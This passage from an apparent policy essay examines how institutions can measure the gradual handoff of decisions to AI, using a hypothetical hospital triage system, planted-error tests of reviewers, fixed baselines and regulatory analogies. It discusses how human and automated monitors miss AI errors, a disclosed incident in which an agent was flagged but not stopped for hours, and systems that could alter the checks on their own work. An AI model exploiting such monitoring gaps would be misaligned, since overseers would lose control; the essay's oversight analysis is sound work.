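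Such rights are weaker when the supplier builds on another company's model. Zava cites Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, giving suppliers that depended on the model 61 days to move their customers. If a third party controls the retirement, the GSA clause requires the supplier only to pass on the news within five business days and to use its best efforts to provide the successor. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking before signing which outside models the product uses and when their makers plan to retire them.

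Returning to old software also does not bring back old working practices. If the invented hospital reversed the update that reroutes patients, it would still have one night nurse instead of two. It would do better to keep the second nursing post until it had tested the update and no longer expected to need to reverse it.

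## How can accumulated delegation be measured?

Existing rules measure change for other purposes. The FDA compares a device with the version it last cleared, Directive 3000.09 lists five kinds of difference between weapons, and Article 72 adds up the prices of contract changes. None of these methods measures how much of a decision has moved from people to software. To measure that, an institution needs something to count, a test of whether its reviewers still catch mistakes, and a fixed baseline for the count.

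### Four stages of a task

The best-known model comes from human factors research. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so two systems that both "do triage" may take over very different amounts of it.

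In the hypothetical emergency department, people did all four stages at the start. Two years later, software played a large part in each stage for patients with low scores.

| Stage | Month 0 | Month 24, patients with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Nurses see the patient and read the notes | Software summarises the notes and hides some alerts |
| Analysing it | Nurses judge how urgent the case is | Software suggests a score, which a nurse can change |
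| Choosing | Nurses decide where the patient waits | Software picks the clinic unless a nurse objects |
| Acting | Staff move or discharge the patient | Software reroutes the patient, and an agent books transport |

Counting AI products would measure this shift poorly. A hospital with 30 tools that summarise documents may have delegated less than one with a single tool that works at all four stages.

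Measures of delegation across a whole institution are more useful if they count review separately from other work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes measures for AI companies that pass their own research to AI agents. It distinguishes the delegation of work, of the review of that work, and of decisions such as whether to release a model. According to the companies' published figures, they have delegated work more than review or decisions. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that the company merged by November 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI "leads", with people supervising and approving, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

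Pistillo and colleagues argue that measures of volume are close to their maximum and provide little information about quality. Once software writes nearly all the code, the share it writes can hardly rise, although people may still be handing over review and decisions. A hospital would have the same problem if it tracked only the share of patients who receive a software score. It might reach 100% in month 4 and stay there while the score came to determine the queue, the alerts and the choice of destination.

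### An authority register

An authority register records, for each decision, what a system does, what a person does and what happens if the person does nothing. In *HAIF*, the project-management specialist Bara (2026) proposes a similar "delegation registry" for teams that work with AI. It lists each delegated task, the degree of autonomy, the reason for it and the results so far. A team that delegates a task without an entry breaks the rules. Bara has not yet tested the scheme in the field.

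A high-consequence institution would also need to record who or what holds power in practice. The following entry covers one decision in the emergency department: where a low-risk patient should go at night.

| Field | Month 0 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the options? | The triage nurses | The software, which proposes the clinic |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The patient stays | The patient goes to the clinic |
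| How long does a person have to object? | No limit | Five minutes |
| Who can reverse the result? | Either nurse, at any time | The night nurse, until the taxi leaves |
| Who could still do the task unaided? | Two nurses | One nurse, whom nobody has tested |

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. The register should therefore name whoever or whatever draws up the list of options, as well as the person who picks from it.

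**The time to object** means little until it is compared with the time a proper check takes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, makes this comparison one of five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow. If a nurse needs six minutes to assess a patient, a five-minute window is too short even if she has nothing else to do. If the software reroutes eight patients an hour, proper checks would also take 48 minutes of every hour. In such cases, Ghanem advises organisations to stop pretending that a person approves each action, and either to set limits within which the software may act alone or not to automate the action.

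*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how easily they can be undone, from R0 for reading something to R4 for actions that reach the outside world. A tool that nobody has classified normally counts as R4. An organisation can lower the class of some actions by saving the earlier state first, but a saved copy of a file does not undo a payment or a disclosure. A hospital can easily cancel a taxi but may need hours to find a patient who has already gone home, so it could treat each action as irreversible until someone has shown how to undo it.

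The **unaided ability** field should list people by name, with the date each person last did the task without the software. Bara recommends regular periods of work without AI, which would supply these dates and maintain the skill.

The register also needs a history. If staff overwrite entries when something changes, they have no earlier record to compare with the current one. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) describes mandates that tie permitted acts to named actors, a period of validity, a level of exposure and rules for recovery, and it requires a version number for everything relevant to the decision. If the register kept versions in a similar way, a reviewer in month 24 could compare the two columns above.

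Writing down where the software's authority ends also helps. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an institution has authorised in advance. In their example, an agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by less than a set amount, but must ask a person before rebooking an international one. Each time someone widens the envelope, the register gains an entry with a date and a name.

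Even a careful register mostly describes formal arrangements, so it can list a veto that no one has used for a year. Bara also concedes that a list of delegated tasks fits poorly when a professional develops a plan with an AI system over 40 turns of conversation, because there is no single output to delegate or check. The institution therefore also has to measure what people actually do.

### Why 98% agreement can mean two things

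The easiest measure is the weight α, the share of the software's recommendations that staff do not override. It measures the software's influence, but not whether that influence is justified.

Two hospitals can have the same agreement rate even if one misses far more of its software's mistakes. Suppose each recorded 1,000 recommendations and 20 overrides, so both have 98% agreement. At the first, the software made 20 mistakes and the nurses caught all of them. At the second, the software made 80 mistakes. The nurses there caught ten and also overrode ten correct recommendations, so they missed 70 mistakes.

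The reason is that the override rate mixes three quantities:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the software's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. At the first hospital, e is 2%, c is 100% and f is zero. At the second, e is 8%, c is 12.5% and f is about 1.1%. The single observed number is not enough to determine e, c and f.

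A rising agreement rate is just as hard to interpret, except in the extreme case. As Ghanem observes, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output.

Good results can also mislead when an organisation judges a system by output that people have already corrected. Azevedo (2026) calls this "masking" in *Minimal Oversight*. If a system is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, the delivered work is right 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.7 = 90% of the time. A manager who looks only at the 90% may conclude that the system no longer needs its reviewers, but accuracy will fall to 67% without them. The emergency department may have made this mistake in month 17, when it cut the second night nurse because the queue was moving well. Azevedo's wider theory rests mainly on simulations, but the arithmetic of masking follows from the definition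 alone. The remedy is to record the software's original output and the final decision separately.

### A planted-error test

An institution can measure the catch rate c by planting known errors. Suppose the hospital shows its nurses 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which contain deliberate mistakes. The nurses override 20 recommendations in all, so agreement is 98%. But only six of those overrides concern planted errors, so the catch rate is 6 ÷ 20 = 30%.

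The same test gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. Suppose experts examine the other 14 overrides and confirm that nine corrected real mistakes by the software. If the nurses also catch 30% of real errors, the 980 ordinary recommendations contained about 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30 real errors, of which about 21 reached patients. The software's error rate would be about 3%.

Twenty planted errors are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so the number of real errors could be anywhere from 17 to 75. With 200 planted errors and 60 catches, the interval narrows to roughly 24% to 37%. The hospital could plant that many over several months, as long as nothing important changed in the meantime. Even the small test rules out the possibility that nurses catch nearly everything.

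The catch rate also shows whether more checking would be enough. Azevedo derives the share of output that people must review to reach a given quality:

share to review = (target − software's accuracy) ÷ (software's error rate × catch rate)

If the software is right 97% of the time and the nurses catch 80% of the errors in the cases they review, they would have to review 0.02 ÷ (0.03 × 0.8) = 83% of cases to reach 99% accuracy. If they catch only 30%, the required share is 222%, which is impossible, and reviewing every case would raise accuracy to only 97.9%. The hospital would then need better software or better reviewing conditions to reach the target.

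Planted errors are already routine in some fields. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories face sanctions if they don't process test samples whose known results are withheld from them. Outside testers, including their own organisation, Apollo Research, have planted failures to test the automated monitors at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors.

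In the *EduPanel* (2026) trial, experts checking an AI system's judgments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The planted-error test should therefore record the final decision as well as whether the reviewer noticed a problem. Rating videos differs greatly from emergency medicine, so the 44% figure may not apply there.

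The result also applies only to the combination of people and software tested. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's ability to spot false matches by face recognition software differed significantly between algorithms, even when the algorithms were about equally accurate. The reviewers' own false positive rates varied nearly twofold across four commercial products. Some products' mistakes presumably look more convincing. A hospital that installs a new model with the same accuracy as the old one should therefore repeat the test, because its nurses may be worse at catching the new model's mistakes.

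The test needs some precautions:

- Planted errors must never reach a patient. The hospital can use altered records of past patients, or have a second person ready to stop each planted case.
- The errors should resemble real ones. Nurses will catch an absurd recommendation more easily than a plausible one, which would inflate the catch rate.
- Reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate detection in ordinary work for this reason.
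- A planted case that nobody opened counts as a miss. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a report that calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so checks that had failed to run vanished from the total.

The hospital should also give nurses some of the same cases without the software's advice. If they do well alone but badly with the software, they probably lack time or attention, or trust it too much. If they do badly both ways, they may have lost the skill or never had it.

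A caught error can still do harm if nobody stops it in time. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up the time from an AI agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A planted-error test that ended when the review began would have counted this as a success. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues more generally that oversight depends on detectable errors, people able to detect them, and interventions that work.

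### Counting from a fixed point

Once an institution has a measure it trusts, it must decide what to compare new readings with. Suppose the hospital tracks the share of patients whose destination the software decides without a nurse's own assessment. At the last full review, the share was 10%. The hospital promises a new review if the share rises by 10 percentage points, then makes a series of changes that each add 4 points.

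| | Share | Rise over the previous version (rolling baseline) | Rise since the last full review (fixed baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last full review | 10% | – | – |
| After change 1 | 14% | 4 | 4 |
| After change 2 | 18% | 4 | 8 |
| After change 3 | 22% | 4 | 12: review |

The third change triggers a review if the baseline is fixed. A rolling baseline would never trigger one, even if twenty such changes took the share from 10% to 90%, because each change would still be a rise of only four points.

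However, a net total can miss changes in which decisions are delegated. The hospital might give the software six more points' worth of patients with chest pain and return six points' worth of patients with sprained ankles to the nurses. The total would stay the same, but the software would be handling much more dangerous decisions. Separate totals for each kind of decision, or at least for each level of possible harm, would show the change.

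The fixed baseline must also move at some point, or the trigger would stay on forever after the first review. The natural time to move it is after a full reassessment approves the system as it now is. But a hospital that accepted a 12-point rise at every review could still drift a long way in a decade, so it can keep a second, older baseline to guard against this.

### Two laws with different baselines

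US defence law measures accumulated cost growth. Under the Nunn-McCurdy rules, the Pentagon compares a major weapons programme's unit cost with both its current and original baselines. The thresholds for cost growth are lower against the current baseline.

| Breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% |

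Suppose a missile originally costs $1 million, its price rises by 12% four times, and the Pentagon revises the current baseline after each rise. The price goes to $1.12 million, $1.25 million, $1.40 million and $1.57 million. No single rise reaches 15%, but the third takes the price 40% above the original, a significant breach, and the fourth takes it 57% above, a critical one.

Congress added the original baseline in 2006 because the Pentagon could avoid a breach by revising the only baseline then in use. A significant breach requires a report to Congress. After a critical breach, the programme ends by default unless the Secretary of Defense reassesses it and certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do. The original baseline generally changes only after such a reassessment, so it is hard to restart the count of cost growth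 without anyone noticing.

US nuclear regulation takes the opposite approach and compares each change with a baseline that moves. Rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator of a nuclear power plant change the plant or its procedures without prior approval if the change passes a set of tests. For example, the change may cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the plant's safety report covers, and it may not make a new type of accident possible. The operator compares each change with the safety report "as updated", which includes earlier changes made under the same rule. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the nuclear regulator's rules by November 2026, so this wording may have changed.

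Under the industry's guidance on the rule, an increase in the estimated radiation dose from an accident counts as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. If each change uses the full tenth, 90% of the gap remains after one change and about 35% (0.9 to the power of 10) after ten. The operator could therefore use up nearly two-thirds of the margin through changes that each count as minimal. The allowed increase shrinks as the estimate approaches the limit, and the guidance sets a further cap on the dose, which may stop the series sooner. Operators must also send the regulator a summary of their changes at least every two years.

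A rolling baseline is less dangerous in a nuclear plant because accumulated changes eventually meet firm limits. Delegation rarely has such limits. No regulation sets a maximum share of patients whom software may send home, for example, so a hospital that copied the nuclear rule's comparison without its limits would copy only the weak part. The Nunn-McCurdy model suits a hospital better, with a lower threshold for change since the last review and a higher one for change since the system's introduction.

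### The cumulative sum test

A fixed baseline with a threshold works well for detecting large shifts but less well for small, persistent ones. Suppose the night nurse normally leaves 20% of rerouted patients' records unopened, and the hospital will investigate if this share exceeds 25%. If the share rises to 23% and stays there, it won't trigger an investigation, although the change is real and may affect hundreds of patients a year.

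Factories have used the cumulative sum test for this problem since the 1950s. It adds up small excesses over time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

S_t is the running total in week t, starting at zero. x_t is the amount by which that week's figure exceeds the fixed baseline. An allowance k is subtracted each week so that ordinary fluctuation does not build up. The total can never fall below zero, so a run of good weeks cannot accumulate credit against later bad ones. The alarm sounds when S_t rises above a limit h.

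With a baseline of 20%, k = 1 and h = 5, six weeks might look like this:

| Week | Records unopened | x_t | Calculation | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 22% | 2 | 0 + 2 − 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 23% | 3 | 1 + 3 − 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 22% | 2 | 3 + 2 − 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 23% | 3 | 4 + 3 − 1 | 6: alarm |

No week came near 25%, but the test raises the alarm in the sixth week. This result depends on the fixed baseline. If the hospital calculated x_t from the previous week's figure, the six values would be 1, −1, 2, 1, −1 and 1, so the total would never exceed 1 and the test would raise no alarm.

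A common rule sets k at half the shift the institution wants to detect. A higher h gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. With the values above, a steady excess of three points sounds the alarm in the third week, and a steady excess of two points sounds it in the sixth. A steady excess of one point never sounds the alarm, because the allowance k cancels it. The hospital can choose h by running the test on past data from a period when it believes nothing was wrong.

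Past data should include periods with many errors, because errors may come in clusters. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze et al., 2026) compared ways of predicting mistakes by AI agents. In two datasets, models that used earlier incidents predicted later ones better than models that did not. The analysis is exploratory and some of the labels are provisional. If clusters are common, a short burst of errors can push the total over h without any lasting change. A burst is a good reason to check more closely for a while, but the alarm would not by itself justify reassessing the whole department.

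The test also cannot tell good change from bad, so the hospital should follow an alarm with a planted-error test.

### When adding up is not enough

All these methods assume that the institution can express each change as an amount and add the amounts together. That assumption fails when changes depend on one another. In the worst case, two changes that are each harmless on their own together remove the last independent check.

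Suppose 1,000 urgent patients come to the emergency department in a year, and the software gives 20 of them a score that is too low. Two checks remain. Alerts about abnormal pulse or blood pressure catch 90% of these patients, and a second nurse who walks through the waiting room catches 80%. If the two checks fail independently, the expected number of missed patients is:

| Checks in place | Calculation | Patients missed |
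|---|---|---|
| Alerts and second nurse | 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second nurse only | 20 × 0.2 | 4 |
| Alerts only | 20 × 0.1 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 |

Hiding the alerts alone adds 3.6 missed patients, and removing the nurse alone adds 1.6. Making both changes adds 19.6, far more than the 5.2 obtained by summing the separate effects. If the hospital had scored each change at four points, the total would have been eight, still below a review threshold of ten.

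The right score for removing the nurse depends on whether the alerts are still there, so better scores would not solve this. Armesto and Kolb state, as a general principle for AI agents, that an institution may authorise every step of a sequence and still prohibit the sequence. For example, a clerk may draft or approve a payment, but may not do both for the same payment. To apply such a rule, someone has to look at the whole sequence.

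The calculation above also assumed that the checks fail independently, which often overstates how much they catch. An alert that relies on the same model as the triage score may overlook the same patients. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which a check misses the system's own errors by the rate at which it misses independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means that the check and the system fail independently. If the alerts miss 10% of planted errors but 50% of the patients whom the score underrated, the ratio is 5. With no second nurse, the department would then miss ten patients a year instead of two.

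Buying the check from another supplier may help less than it seems to, because different companies train their models on overlapping data. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever either model changes. Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either. A nurse who reads the software's score before she sees the patient may adopt its mistake, so Ghanem wants reviewers to form a judgment before they see the machine's answer. Researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of AI models, but Ghanem acknowledges that it is still a hypothesis that the models that write, defend and test software all fail together.

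Some triggers must therefore be structural, meaning that they depend on how the checks are arranged and not on a total. An institution could require a full review whenever a change would have one of these effects:

- it leaves a dangerous decision without any independent check
- it removes the last person who can reverse a result in time, or who can do the task unaided
- it lets a system alter or switch off the check on its own work
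- it gives software a decision that the institution had reserved for people

The last condition requires a list, drawn up in advance, of decisions that will not be delegated. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to publish such a list, with decisions such as approving a large training run, and to report any case in which an agent made one of them anyway. They also suggest planting flawed proposals among those sent to the human decision-makers, to test whether they still judge the proposals or simply approve them.

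The authority register contains most of the information needed for the other conditions. For each decision, staff can list the remaining checks, cross out any that depend on the same model or on a person who sees the score first, and count what is left. By month 17 in the emergency department, the list for patients with low scores would have contained one independent check, the second night nurse, whose post the hospital was about to cut. A structural trigger would have required a review then, eight months before the woman with nausea arrived.

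## Why do review triggers fail, and what do reviews cost?

An institution that measures delegation accurately can still avoid a review. Its managers may, often in good faith, split a change into parts, describe a system that makes decisions as advisory, or conclude that their own change is minor. Similar problems have arisen in environmental law for decades, because a developer may avoid years of assessment by keeping a project small on paper.

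### Projects split into small parts

EU law requires an environmental impact assessment before authorities approve certain kinds of project that are likely to have significant effects. National governments may set size thresholds for some of these kinds. In 1999 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, whose thresholds let developers avoid assessment by splitting a project into smaller ones. Ireland did not dispute that no peat extraction project had ever been assessed, even though machines had greatly intensified the digging.

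The European Commission's *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022) collects this ruling and later ones that follow it. Under these rulings, projects that are likely to have significant effects together must not all escape assessment. The test concerns the result, so it also suits creeping automation, where different managers may propose related changes without intending to evade review.

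Authorities that approve a project in stages must assess it before the main decision, or assess it as a whole later if they could not identify all its effects at first. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess* describes a ruling that stops authorities from permitting individual buildings in a larger development before assessing the whole development. A hospital could likewise hold back the first module of a triage system until it had assessed the modules it already planned to add.

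In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that most changes to existing projects get only a preliminary screening, according to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*. Only major works with risks similar to or greater than those of the original project would need a full assessment. If authorities judged each change alone, a site could add ten extensions, each with a third of the original risk, without a full assessment. The summary mentions no repeal of the ban on splitting projects, so courts might still add the extensions together.

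The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 30 September, and The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) reported that the Irish presidency wanted a deal by the end of the year. Parliament adopted its position on 25 November by 367 votes to 268, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, and still had to negotiate with the Council.

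Protection against splitting has already weakened in the United States. The 1978 rules under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) barred agencies from making an action's effects count as insignificant by calling the action temporary or "breaking it down into small component parts". Later governments amended those rules, and an interim rule published in February 2025 removed the government-wide regulations. A final rule in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed the removal on 8 January 2026. Agencies now rely on their own procedures. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has objected to the Agriculture Department's approach to segmentation, the American term for splitting.

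Courts have also given agencies more freedom to decide what counts as part of a project, following the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline expansion in which the energy regulator left previously approved compressor replacements out of its environmental review. A federal appeals court accepted this as a "manageable line". NAEP, the environmental professionals' association, found that agencies had won 92% of the 13 cases published after the Supreme Court's decision. *How Much Deference To Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County?* (Jaffe, 2026) argues that courts' deference has grown but is not unlimited.

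A ban on splitting is therefore workable, but its strength depends on who decides which changes belong together. In Europe, outsiders can ask a court to decide. A hospital's patients usually have no such right, so the hospital would need an independent reviewer with the power to group changes.

### Decision systems described as advice

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of software that "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says software meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by keeping human managers in the main decision-making role, as Fisher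 Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* notes.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 33% of the weight, an interview 34% and experience 33%. The law does not apply, but it would if the score had 34% and the interview 33%. The official weights are also a poor guide to the score's influence if busy recruiters rarely interview anyone with a low score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), an early test of the law, student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that it did not cover their software, and an outsider could not tell which.

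The remedy is to classify a system by how people use it. An institution can check how often the final decision differs from the software's recommendation, and what happens to cases the software ranks low. The city's enforcement agency has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate, which should reveal more than a company's description. Canada's broader test includes software that merely assists an official, which leaves less room for relabelling but also covers more harmless tools.

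### Owners who judge their own changes

In 2010 and 2011 Southern California Edison installed new steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre nuclear plant. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on plant changes, the company judged for itself whether it needed the regulator's approval. It concluded that it needed approval only for some related changes to technical specifications. In January 2012 a tube in one generator leaked. The radiation dose to the public was tiny, but the company found unexpected wear in both reactors' generators and closed the plant permanently in 2013.

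The inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the company's screening omitted at least 14 changes in its methods of analysis. NRC inspectors had examined the company's evaluation in 2009 and found no problem. The inspector general concluded that there was "no assurance" that the inspectors were right, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. Utility Dive reports that a former senior NRC official thought a full licence review might have exposed the design flaw.

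NRC staff disagreed. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) attributes the wear to a design error that nobody had recognised, so the company could not have considered it in its evaluation. Later inspectors also found that the decision not to seek approval was consistent with the rule. San Onofre is therefore good evidence that an owner's screening can be incomplete and that inspectors can miss the gaps, but weak evidence that outside approval would have prevented the leak.

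The staff also found a misleading sentence in the industry's guidance. A plant owner could have read it as permission to compare a revised method of analysis with the previous revision, when the correct comparison was with the version in the plant's safety report. Under that reading, the baseline would have changed with every revision.

New York City's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. A 2026 state audit found that agencies reported their own AI tools and that the city assessed risks on a "consultative or voluntary basis" (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). By April, the city had only partly implemented recommendations from 2023 (City & State, 2026). In the US military, the services themselves first judge whether a weapon needs senior review. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven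 years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet needed senior review.

A recent Belgian case offers a remedy. Flemish law let a municipality or province decide on permits for its own projects that needed only an environmental screening. In May 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that whoever screens a public body's own project must have real autonomy, including separate staff and resources. Chambers and Partners' *Municipalities provinces no longer authorised to make decisions regarding their own projects* reports that Belgium's Constitutional Court then annulled the Flemish provision. Provinces have since decided on such municipal projects, and the Flemish government on provincial ones.

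The ruling matters for AI because it covers the screening as well as the full assessment. If a triage project's manager decides that no review is needed, an independent committee never sees the case. A hospital could give the screening to someone outside the project or to a neighbouring hospital.

US nuclear regulation, by contrast, is moving toward less prior review. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* explains that a rule the NRC proposed in 2026 would let plant owners change some methods of analysis without the prior review they now need, if they had an acceptable programme for verifying the new methods. The NRC's chairman said that the wider proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism". Requiring fewer prior reviews could free reviewers for more important work, but it would also increase reliance on owners' judgment.

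### Emergency exemptions that become routine

Britain banned outdoor use of thiamethoxam, an insecticide that can harm bees, in 2018. The law still allowed emergency authorisations of up to 120 days, and the government granted one for sugar beet every year from 2021 to 2024. In 2021 farmers did not use the insecticide, because the forecast level of crop disease stayed below a set threshold. The government refused a fifth authorisation in January 2025. The threshold prevented use at least once, but the 120-day limit did not stop the government from granting new authorisations year after year.

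The EU Court of Justice has set stricter conditions for skipping an environmental assessment. In 2015 Belgium extended the operation of two old nuclear reactors by ten years without an assessment, and later cited the security of its electricity supply. The Court ruled that a country must show that the threat to supply is reasonably probable and that the project is too urgent to wait for an assessment. The country must also consider another form of assessment, publish the information it obtains and give the European Commission its reasons before it approves the project.

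An emergency exemption for AI could require a dated reason, a smaller immediate check and a full review within a fixed time. The institution should also limit the number of renewals, because a series of short exemptions can last for years. The Pentagon's waivers for urgent military need have no such limits.

### Reviewers who miss problems and reviews without force

The agency that enforces New York City's hiring law reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper reports that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency also relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

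The obvious remedies are competent reviewers, enough time and a second review of a sample of cases. All of these require resources. After San Onofre, NRC staff noted that more inspection hours for plant changes would require a larger budget or fewer inspections elsewhere. They chose better training and guidance instead.

Even a good review may lack the power to stop anything. NEPA requires US agencies to study environmental effects but not to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in *Seven County*, as Zeeh (2026) recounts. Such a review can inform decision-makers and the public, but a manager who has already chosen a system can read an unfavourable report and go ahead with the system anyway.

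A review can also fail because it comes too late. Ireland approved a wind farm at Derrybrien without an adequate environmental assessment, and construction work set off a large peat slide in 2003. Irish law allowed developers to seek permission after building. The EU Court ruled in 2008 that an assessment made after approval is not equivalent to one made before, and in 2019 it fined Ireland €5 million plus €15,000 a day for failing to correct the problem. The wind farm closed in 2022 after the planning board refused permission.

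The long dispute shows how hard it is to reject something once it is in use. Before reviewing an AI system, an institution should therefore decide what happens if the system fails the review, and it should keep the staff and procedures it would need to work without the system.

### Does outside approval prevent failures?

The best-known evidence on software changes comes from surveys reported in *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018). Organisations that required approval from a manager or committee outside the development team released changes more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure. They did not have a lower rate of failed changes. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work did better.

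These surveys are evidence against sending every software update to a committee, but they show only a correlation. Organisations with fragile systems may have adopted more approvals because of earlier failures. The surveys also predate AI-written software and mostly concern failures that a team can see and reverse. They would not count a gradual loss of nurses' ability to overrule a score as a failed change. They therefore provide little evidence about an occasional review of many changes together.

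Approval can be slow. The median review time for machine-learning devices that went through 510(k) in 2024 was 151 days, according to the study of that year's devices. The Commission's proposal on environmental assessments responds to a 2024 report that attributed delays to power grids and other projects to long and uncertain permit procedures. Ireland lost the 1999 case over project splitting but now plans thresholds that would free most small housing schemes from formal screening, according to Arthur Cox's *Environment and Planning*. This could save a lot of work, as long as the authorities still look at neighbouring schemes together.

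### Security repairs that cannot wait

AI now finds software flaws faster than organisations repair them, so a review committee that once kept up can quickly fall behind. Suppose a hospital's suppliers used to send 20 security updates a month and now send 60, while the committee can review 30. The backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 180 after six months. Attackers can study a published update to find the flaw it repairs, so an unrepaired flaw can become more dangerous to a hospital once the update is released.

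Such delays can leave computers open to attack. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited 59 days later. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. The trusts had various reasons for not updating their computers, but a slow approval committee would have left them equally exposed.

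Unchecked updates are dangerous too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. A staged release, which sends the update to a small group of computers first, can reveal such a fault within hours and delays fixes far less than a committee review would.

Security repairs that leave decision authority unchanged should therefore go ahead without a review of delegation. Some repairs do change it. A repair might make nurses log in again before they overrule the software, which would use up part of their five minutes to object. A supplier might also combine a repair with a feature that recommends discharges. In the first case, the hospital could install the repair at once and give nurses more time to object. In the second, it could install the update with the new feature switched off.

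### When a better system waits

Delay can also deprive patients of the benefits of better software. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms and helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each one. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

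A programme that screens 100,000 women a year could thus find about 140 more cancers a year. If it waited 151 days for approval, it would miss about 58 of them at that screening. Not all of these would lead to deaths, because doctors would find some later in time to treat them, and others would never have caused harm. But the delay would still harm some patients, and a committee may overlook this because nobody can identify them.

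The trial also supports the case for assessment. It tested the software and the new division of work together, so it could show that fewer readings did not mean fewer detected cancers. A programme that added the AI first and removed the second reader a year later, with a separate approval for each step, would not have had this evidence.

An accumulation trigger need not stop a system that is already running. The institution could keep using the current version and pause further delegation during the review. The review would then delay only new transfers of authority, unless reviewers found a danger that justified reversing earlier ones.

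### The case against accumulation triggers

Thresholds that rely on words such as "significant" lead to disputes, as the FDA found when Congress made it withdraw its 2011 draft guidance on device changes. A numerical threshold is clearer but partly arbitrary, and managers can aim to stay just below it. If every small change counts towards the threshold, staff may put off useful improvements to avoid a review.

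False alarms are a second problem. Suppose a hospital monitors 50 decisions each month, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm. It can expect 50 × 12 × 0.02 = 12 unnecessary reviews a year. If two dangerous changes also occur and the triggers catch both, 12 of the 14 reviews will find nothing. Reviewers may then start to copy the previous report, and managers may treat the signed form as proof of safety. The Nimrod's poor safety assessment shows that this can happen even with a large budget.

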